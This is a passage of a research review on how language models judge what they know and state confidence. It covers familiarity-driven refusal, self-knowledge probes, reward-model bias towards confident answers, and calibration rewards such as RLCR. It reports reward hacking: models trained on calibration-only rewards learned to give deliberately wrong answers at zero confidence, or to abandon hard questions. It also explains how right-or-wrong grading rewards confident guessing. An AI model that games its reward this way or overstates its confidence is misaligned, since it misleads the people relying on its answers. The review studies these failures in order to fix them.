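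The same mechanism can fail. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This resembles Reder's arithmetic experiments with familiar numbers. In both cases, familiarity with part of the question is treated as knowledge of the answer. But people then search their memory, and the feeling can weaken if they find nothing. In the Karpathy example, the lack of a real answer didn't restore the refusal.

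The circuit study is based on a few prompts, and its interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names also failed to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, so the study's account is incomplete.

Earlier work on a larger set of names supports part of this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether Gemma 2 could recall facts about them. They found features that distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. Strengthening the main feature for unknown names made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. The researchers found these features in the base model, but the features also affected refusals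 in the version trained to chat. Learning to predict text therefore seems to produce an internal signal of which names are familiar, which later training connects to refusal.

Other cues can also trigger a refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3 1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events mentioned a year. The model refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to have depended more on a date in the question than on whether it knew the answer.

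### Could an outsider make the same judgement?

You can tell whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, information about your own state that an observer doesn't have. If a model judges a question answerable because it contains a famous name, the model may have no such access, since another model could use the same cue.

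*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing whether a model's report about itself is more accurate than the report of another model that sees the same text. It applies this test to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Models can sometimes tell whether their own temperature was high or low, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that other models could infer it equally well from the prompt and the resulting sentence.

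Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test for a feeling of knowing in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict, before answering a question, whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama seemed to have no advantage in judging itself.

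However, Llama answers about 78.3% of the questions on this test correctly. A predictor that always expected Llama to be right would have scored about as well as either model, so there could be a real difference in what the models know that these two figures don't show. Xiao and colleagues have other evidence that outsiders can do well. A small Qwen model trained on the records of eight models predicted Llama 3.1 8B's correctness better than one trained on Llama's record alone (AUROC 0.890 versus 0.857). Evidently, much of what makes a question hard for one model also makes it hard for others.

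Models often get the same questions right, which could conceal private information a model has about its own correctness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's on the same question. On the full tests, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But on factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe could use signs of one model's success to predict the other's.

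When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its factual correctness about 5% better than the other model's activations did. This advantage grew in later layers, as expected if it came from models retrieving their own memories, and there was no advantage in mathematics. Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the probe that reads the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now leads to the wrong prediction. The result is evidence that private information exists, but it overstates how much that information would help on ordinary questions.

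The advantage of activations over the question's wording also varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations added little to predictions of Qwen3 1.7B's correctness, but in Llama 3.2 3B they beat predictions from the question by 21 to 25 percentage points on two sets of trivia. This may be partly because Llama's developers had trained its family of models to refuse questions that they tended to get confidently wrong.

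Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge disagree too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes work by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a comparison similar to Binder's, testing how well Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B could predict how changing a prompt would change their own and each other's replies. Neither model predicted the changes in its own replies better than the other model did.

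*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this self-knowledge advantage could come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. A model might still explain itself well without monitoring its internal state, because the same habits shape both its answers and its explanations.

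A feeling of knowing doesn't always require privileged access. If it comes from the familiarity of the question, as Reder proposed, an observer who knows what is familiar to the person could often predict it. The fragments in Koriat's account are more private, because they come to mind only for the person searching. Ashuach and colleagues' result on factual questions suggests that models contain something comparable, but they read it with a probe and didn't test whether a model uses it when judging what it knows.

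## How does training on human expressions of certainty distort what models report?

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example replies to requests. Preference training pushes it towards replies that people like, and many developers finish with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a program's check. Any of these stages could distort stated confidence or answer probability, and either can change without the other.

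### Learning from people who knew more

Pretraining tends to make answer probabilities accurate. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to continuations that occur only 70% of the time, it can improve its training score by lowering that probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use a version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to explain why base models should be roughly calibrated. If scaling the probabilities of all the likely responses up or down would improve the score, training should already have made that change.

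They also reprint a plot from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's answer probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning. The plot shows that calibration can get worse late in training, but it covers only the probabilities of the letters A to D, not the confidence GPT-4 would have stated.

Expressions of certainty in the training text reflect what the writers knew. An obituary gives a date of birth without hedging because its writer had good reason to be sure of it. A model that has read the obituary once may learn to write such a sentence without learning the date. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only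 once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The theorem is about errors, not tone. Models plausibly also copy the certainty of the writers they learn from, but the evidence is thin. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as mimicry of language in the training set, based partly on *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). In that experiment, researchers added expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia questions, and models answered less accurately after expressions of high certainty than after those of low certainty. Models evidently react to such phrases in ways their meaning doesn't justify. But the phrases were in the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show why models use them about their own answers.

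In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested the idea more directly, using models whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence rating and the rating itself. They then estimated how strongly each text influenced the model's reply by checking whether training on the text would change the model in the same direction as training on the reply.

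Texts about the topic had more influence than texts about confidence in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, compared with 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that the largest model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

A further check makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers repeated the calculation after removing the stated confidence from the reply, and the results barely changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a method that finds the sources of stated confidence should give a different answer when there is no stated confidence to explain. Their method may instead measure what influenced the question, the answer and the request. The influence scores are also estimates, and nobody retrained the models without the texts to see whether their confidence changed.

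### Do certainty words have stable meanings?

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still use it consistently. If it always wrote "probably" when its sampling agreement was around 0.9, a reader could learn what the model meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions.

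They told each model to use at most one expression of uncertainty per sentence. For every sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and measured the share that didn't contradict it. An expression's internal confidence is the average of these shares over all the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its internal confidence is 0.8. They treated the absence of a hedge as an expression too.

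Within one set of questions, these averages predicted agreement on new sentences fairly well, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set to another, the errors grew for every model. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what its "probably" meant on one task could badly misread it on another. The same expression also tended to have higher agreement on tasks where the model was more accurate.

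The ranking of the expressions seemed more stable across tasks than their levels of agreement. If "certainly" went with higher agreement than "perhaps" on one task, it usually did on others. But much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

| Model | Rank correlation between tasks | Without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
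| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, whether they hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge they use. This instability may come from people, whose interpretations of such words also vary with context. It could equally come from later training. Liu and Cohan didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so we can't tell which from their study.

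### Raters penalise doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared stages of training in *Relying on the Unreliable*. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version expressed doubt more often than certainty. The version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. LLaMA-2 models also hedged more before tuning than after it.

To find out why, the researchers examined four public collections of human and synthetic preferences that developers had used to train a reward model, which scores replies to guide another model's training. Each collection contains pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The preferences therefore favoured plain statements over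 both doubt and emphatic certainty.

The reward model trained on these collections had a similar bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out expressions of doubt. Leaving them out is enough to make it sound sure, because people in Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

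The differences in the preference data are small, and they don't prove that raters dislike doubt itself, because the hedged replies may also have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often than confident ones. Raters who can't check a claim might also judge it by its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that people are more likely to believe a statement when the writer presents it confidently as fact.

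### Reward models favour high scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, controlled for quality by comparing replies that differed only in their stated confidence. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and told the reward model that each reply should end with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then added a random rating that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

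The table gives results for two dedicated reward models and for Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model whose probabilities can also serve as scores. The first two columns of figures compare a reply with itself. The last two show how often the model preferred the reply the test marks as worse.

| Model | High rating wins, better reply | High rating wins, worse reply | Worse reply wins, no ratings | Worse reply wins with a high rating against a low one |
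|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |

These reward models favored high confidence ratings on both good and bad replies, whereas an ideal model would favor low ratings on the bad ones. Changing the ratings alone made ArmoRM misrank many pairs it had previously ranked correctly.

A biased reward model could make the models trained with it overconfident. To test this, Leng and colleagues corrected the bias by training the reward model further, so that it favoured high confidence ratings on better replies and low ones on worse replies. They then ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model with the same prompts, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence rating.

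The experiment made 24 comparisons, testing two language models on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In all 24, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) with the corrected reward model. The average ECE was 0.31 with the corrected reward model and 0.39 with the original. Because the two runs differed only in the reward model, this is good evidence that a reward model's preferences affect the confidence a model learns to state.

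The correction mostly changed the level of confidence. The average AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.56, so the ratings still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Ordinary preference training did less damage than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it worsened calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning, but ECE rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons and fell slightly on average, from 0.38 to 0.36. This is partly because the models' answers improved. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence even if the model keeps stating near-maximum confidence. Another reason may be that the prompts in ordinary training didn't ask for confidence ratings, so there were few high ratings for the reward model to reinforce. When the researchers added those requests but kept the original reward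 model, average ECE rose to 0.39, mainly because of Llama.

More recent reward models still have a bias against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on a standard ranking and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, though a good reward model should prefer the hedged one because it warns the reader. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

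Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose "low", "medium" or "high" as the confidence label for the right answer, and measured whether it favoured higher labels on questions where it could identify that answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model, 0.27 and 0.18 for the next two, and close to zero for the others. The stronger reward models' preference for confidence therefore depends somewhat on whether they can identify the right answer. Removing the direction associated with hedging from the models' activations reduced the penalty for doubt in all five, which suggests that much of this bias is a fairly simple response to wording. The researchers didn't train any language models with these reward models, so the effect on stated confidence is an inference from Leng and colleagues' experiment.

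### Guessing when errors cost nothing

Rewards for correct answers can discourage models from expressing doubt even when no human judges the reply. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns 0. Guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

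Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets four right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors are free | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesser | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and charging t / (1 − t) points for an error. A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

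Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit. Developers who choose training methods to raise these scores will therefore favour models that guess. This part of their argument is about incentives, and they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules.

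*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers and, by varying amounts, for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The reward for guessing is thus a cause of unwarranted answers.

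Right-or-wrong grading doesn't fully explain inflated confidence ratings. If the grader looks only at the answer, a model that writes "Paris, but I'm only 20% sure" gets the same score as one that writes "Paris, and I'm 95% sure". This rewards the model for answering but not for exaggerating its confidence. A grader that also marks down hedged answers would encourage exaggeration.

### Answer probabilities become sharper

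Post-training (all the stages after pretraining) can also concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this across the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted near-certain errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They also measured the entropy of the first token, which is lower when probability is concentrated on fewer options.

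| After this stage | Near-certain errors, share of all questions | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.28% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 2.82 |
| Preference training | 2.79% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 3.83% | 1.94 |

Answers stayed at about three tokens, so changes in length can't explain the increase. Near-certain right answers can also become more common as probabilities sharpen, so the number of errors alone doesn't prove miscalibration. But in a separate comparison using Mistral 7B, the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose from 4% in the base model to 25% in the tuned one. A calibrated model would get at most about 5% of such answers wrong.

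The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. DPO rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies, relative to the model it started from. If m is the scaled gap, the loss is log(1 + e^−m), which is 0.127 when m is 2 and 0.018 when m is 4. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so it always rewards more confidence in the chosen reply.

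Huang and colleagues tested whether the widening gap matters by capping it, with a limit that depended on how uncertain the model was. With the cap, Mistral 7B made up to 35.3% fewer near-certain errors than with standard DPO after several passes through the training data. The gap therefore causes some of the excess certainty, though most near-certain errors remained.

The chat format also contributes to overconfidence. Huang and colleagues gave tuned models the same bare prompts as base models, without the labels that mark a chat. This removed about half of the increase in near-certain errors for Mistral 7B, two-thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. They attribute most of the overconfidence to the models' changed weights, but these counts support that claim only for Mistral, if at all. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat format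 added much less to calibration error than tuning did.

Post-training doesn't always make token probabilities less useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, one was rewarded for right answers, and one wrote its own solutions while learning from the stronger model's probabilities for each token. The researchers measured how concentrated each copy's next-token probabilities were before it began reasoning and over the finished solution.

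When taken before reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of only 0.32 for predicting which problems the rewarded copy would solve, compared with 0.59 for the original model. The rewarded copy therefore tended to be more certain about problems it would fail. But its certainty over its finished solutions was useful, since voting among only the most confident 10% of them raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same method lowered accuracy for the other two trained copies by about five points. These figures are rough because some of the tests are competition exams with few questions, but they count against a general rule that reinforcement learning destroys confidence signals.

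### Which explanation fits?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for overconfidence after tuning: sharper probabilities, copied style, rewards for guessing, and the loss of the model's internal information about its accuracy. A fifth is that reward models give confident answers higher scores. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they predict different effects on the two signals.

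Loss of internal information is the least convincing general explanation for the distortion. Huang and colleagues trained probes on Mistral 7B's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the middle and late layers, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 in the base model and 0.77 to 0.80 after ten passes of DPO. Token probabilities also often retain information that stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, while the entropy of their token probabilities predicts correctness substantially better.

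Further training can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a Qwen3 4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained copies of it in different ways on the same data, which included examples of self-evaluation. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for more reinforcement learning, and preference training gave results similar to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always help, since near-certain errors quadrupled at that stage in Tülu 3. The training examples may explain the difference, because Tülu's were mostly ordinary replies. Tuning can badly damage self-judgement, as when training on new facts led one model to classify almost every question as answerable, but this damage isn't inevitable.

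Sharpening explains overconfident answer probabilities well, and Huang and colleagues' cap is direct evidence for it, but it explains stated confidence less well. If a model would rate an answer 70 with probability 0.3, 80 with probability 0.3 and 90 with probability 0.4, sharpening could make it write 90 nearly every time. But if 70 had been the most likely rating, the same process would have lowered the model's stated confidence. Something else must make high ratings likely in the first place. Reward models are one such influence, since Leng and colleagues changed the level of stated confidence by changing only the reward model.

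Preference training can't be the only source of high ratings, because base models overstate their confidence too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence, as a percentage, in each of four possible answers, only one of which was right. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their chat format. A model that gave every answer 0% would have an ECE of 0.25, so the base models' average must come largely from ratings that were too high. Base models could be copying this from human writing, if people who state their confidence as a percentage usually choose a high one. Base models also aren't trained to follow requests, so they may not be rating the answer at all.

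The origin of the reward models' bias is also uncertain. Leng and colleagues note that the usual preference data rarely contains explicit confidence ratings, so raters had little opportunity to teach reward models that "Confidence: 9" is better than "Confidence: 2". Zhou and colleagues also found that raters didn't favour emphatic language. The reward models might have generalised from the raters' dislike of hedging. Or, since developers build reward models from language models, they might have learned in pretraining that a high number next to a piece of work usually means the work is good.

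None of these experiments isolates human expressions of certainty as the cause of overconfidence. To do that, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same facts and vary only the expressions of certainty. The first copy would train on the original writers' expressions, and the second on expressions matched to how often the model gets such facts right. The third would train on the matched expressions shuffled among the facts, to control for how common each expression is. If copying human certainty causes overconfidence, the second copy should state better-calibrated confidence than the other two, even when all three are equally accurate.

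## Can training make stated confidence follow the evidence?

Training that rewards only right answers does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Researchers can change this by scoring the confidence as well as the answer. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Under a proper scoring rule, stating the true chance gives the best average score, whatever that chance is.

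Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build a proper scoring rule into a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that outcome. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

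p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so reporting the true chance gives the highest average score. If p is 0.6, a model that reports 0.6 scores 0.36 on average, while one that reports 0.95 scores 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24. A model that reports 0.25 also averages about 0.24, because it understates the chance by the same 0.35.

The reward still favors accuracy. When a model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so answers that are more likely to be right get a higher reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, while one with a 40% chance gets 0.16.

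### Deliberately wrong answers

The reward must include the point for a right answer. Without it, an honest model earns p² − p on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The easiest way for a model to reach that maximum is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the calibration term alone, it learned to do this, reaching perfect calibration with zero accuracy.

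*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also give up on only the questions it would probably get wrong. If the squared penalty counts double, an honest model earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below a half. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better to give up on those questions. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty has no upper limit, and giving up earns more than answering honestly whenever p is below about 0.65.

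The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B was right after training with each reward. The questions require combining facts from several passages, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Penalty subtracted from the point for a right answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared difference, as in RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Twice the squared difference | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
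| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a flawed reward can look safe when it is tested on only one dataset.

RLCR's reward is also related to the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a confidence threshold sets the penalty for an error. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such tests over many thresholds gives a reward that never favours a deliberate error. RLCR's reward is one such average, and it weights low thresholds more than high ones.

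### Results on trained and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that supplies passages to reason from. They removed some or all of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other tests of trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

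| Model | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

This is a large improvement for one extra term in the reward. The rise in AUROC matters more than the better calibration, because relabelling the confidence scores can repair calibration but not a poor ranking. The reward also lowered calibration error much more than the instruction to discuss uncertainty did. With that instruction, the model rewarded only for right answers went from an ECE of 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, while RLCR without the discussion reached 0.09.

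MIT EECS's news article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%, which is consistent with the HotpotQA result. On the six unfamiliar tests, RLCR reduced the error by a little over half compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The remaining errors went in opposite directions on the harder and easier tests. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model got 12.1% right and was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.34. On common-sense questions it got 91.3% right and had an ECE of 0.30. Most of that error must have been underconfidence, since a model that is right 91% of the time has little room to be overconfident. The model seems to have carried over moderate confidence from its training questions and adjusted it too little for either test.

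Results from other models are similar. On unfamiliar tests, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.20 with RLCR, compared with 0.48 with ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.17 and 0.29. RLCR also raised AUROC in both models. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the confidence ratings a model gives before and after its reasoning, and this also improved calibration on unfamiliar science and trivia questions.

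Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested RLCR separately on models trained on mathematics. It again improved calibration but reduced accuracy. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B scored 2 percentage points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a Llama model scored 7 points lower.

Lee and Lee's own variant recovered much of this accuracy and lowered ECE further. In this variant, the model also rates its reasoning. It is penalised for a high rating of the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and for any mismatch between the two ratings when the answer is right. With these penalties, the model no longer does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 48%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from rewarding understatement in models that tend to overstate their confidence.

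### Teaching a model how often it succeeds

Developers can also show a model the confidence ratings it should give. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a preregistered attempt with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers to a question set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. This method needs an answer key, since ten identical wrong answers set the target at 5%, although the study presents it as teaching the model its own consistency.

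The plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on errors. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The model still stated near-maximum confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Restoring the missing questions raised the AUROC to 0.774. When the researcher shuffled the target ratings among the questions, it was 0.501, so the improvement came from the ratings and not from practice with the format. But nearly all the new ratings were either 5% or 95%. The model was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%, so both ratings were too extreme by about 18 points. The share of trivia questions it got right also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. A probe of the untrained model's activations had reached an AUROC of 0.837, so even the successful version's ratings conveyed less about which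 answers were right than the activations already contained. The result also needs replication, because the researcher devised this version after seeing the first one fail.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge, yes or no, whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. A model answered the question and, in a separate conversation, gave its judgement. It earned one point for a right answer and another if its judgement matched the result. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p, saying "yes" earns 2p points on average and saying "no" earns 1, so it should say "yes" when p is above a half. The researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

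Their published rates imply that Qwen2.5 3B originally claimed to know the answers to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these figures rose to 71% and 31%. The improvement carried over to a format not used in training, in which the model could reply "I don't know". Its choice to answer or abstain was appropriate 78% of the time, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the judgement depends on familiar questions. They taught a smaller Qwen model facts about fictional events, then trained its judgement only on ordinary trivia. On the fictional facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This score measures how well "yes" separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0 is chance. Park and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the judgement drew on the model's own knowledge.

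Their other figures make this doubtful. The model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so it would have judged 48.91% of them correctly by saying "no" every time. It actually judged 48.97% correctly. If these figures describe the same answers, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model said "yes" to almost none of the questions. The model would then have failed to recognise most of what it had just learned, and the apparent success would rest on a handful of answers.

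### Penalising exploitable bets

Training can also target coherence, which is whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. If it will bet at those odds, someone can sell it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if it rains and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they fit a single probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book against the model as a training penalty.

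Calculating the loss doesn't require knowing whether it rained. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this property to test models' forecasts about stock returns. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the forecasts ten times as exploitable.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) argues that imitating people may itself make a model incoherent. Suppose text from one context implies a 70% chance that a claim is true, and text from another implies 30%. A model that reproduces both perfectly would price a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true at 70 cents in one context and 30 cents in the other. Someone could buy the bet at 30 cents, sell it back at 70 and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

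In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou tested existing methods and found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two related questions 31% of the time, which is like being surer of the day something happened than of the month. Common methods of reducing calibration error left such contradictions in place. They also trained a model with a Dutch-book penalty on four kinds of logically related questions. The penalty improved coherence more than fine-tuning on the squared-error score did, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

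That comparison favours the penalty because the penalty trains coherence. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of no rain every day is coherent, even in a city where it rains on half the days. Coherence training can remove contradictions from a model's beliefs, but it doesn't show which of two contradictory numbers was closer to the truth.

### Self-knowledge or a learned map?

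A model could improve its confidence ratings by getting better at reading its own state, or by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as a student might learn to write "70%" beside every geometry problem. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports signs of both.

One study trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. A probe read the prediction from the model's activations. On topics left out of training, the predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.73 on average. The confidence the models stated before training had a correlation of only 0.04.

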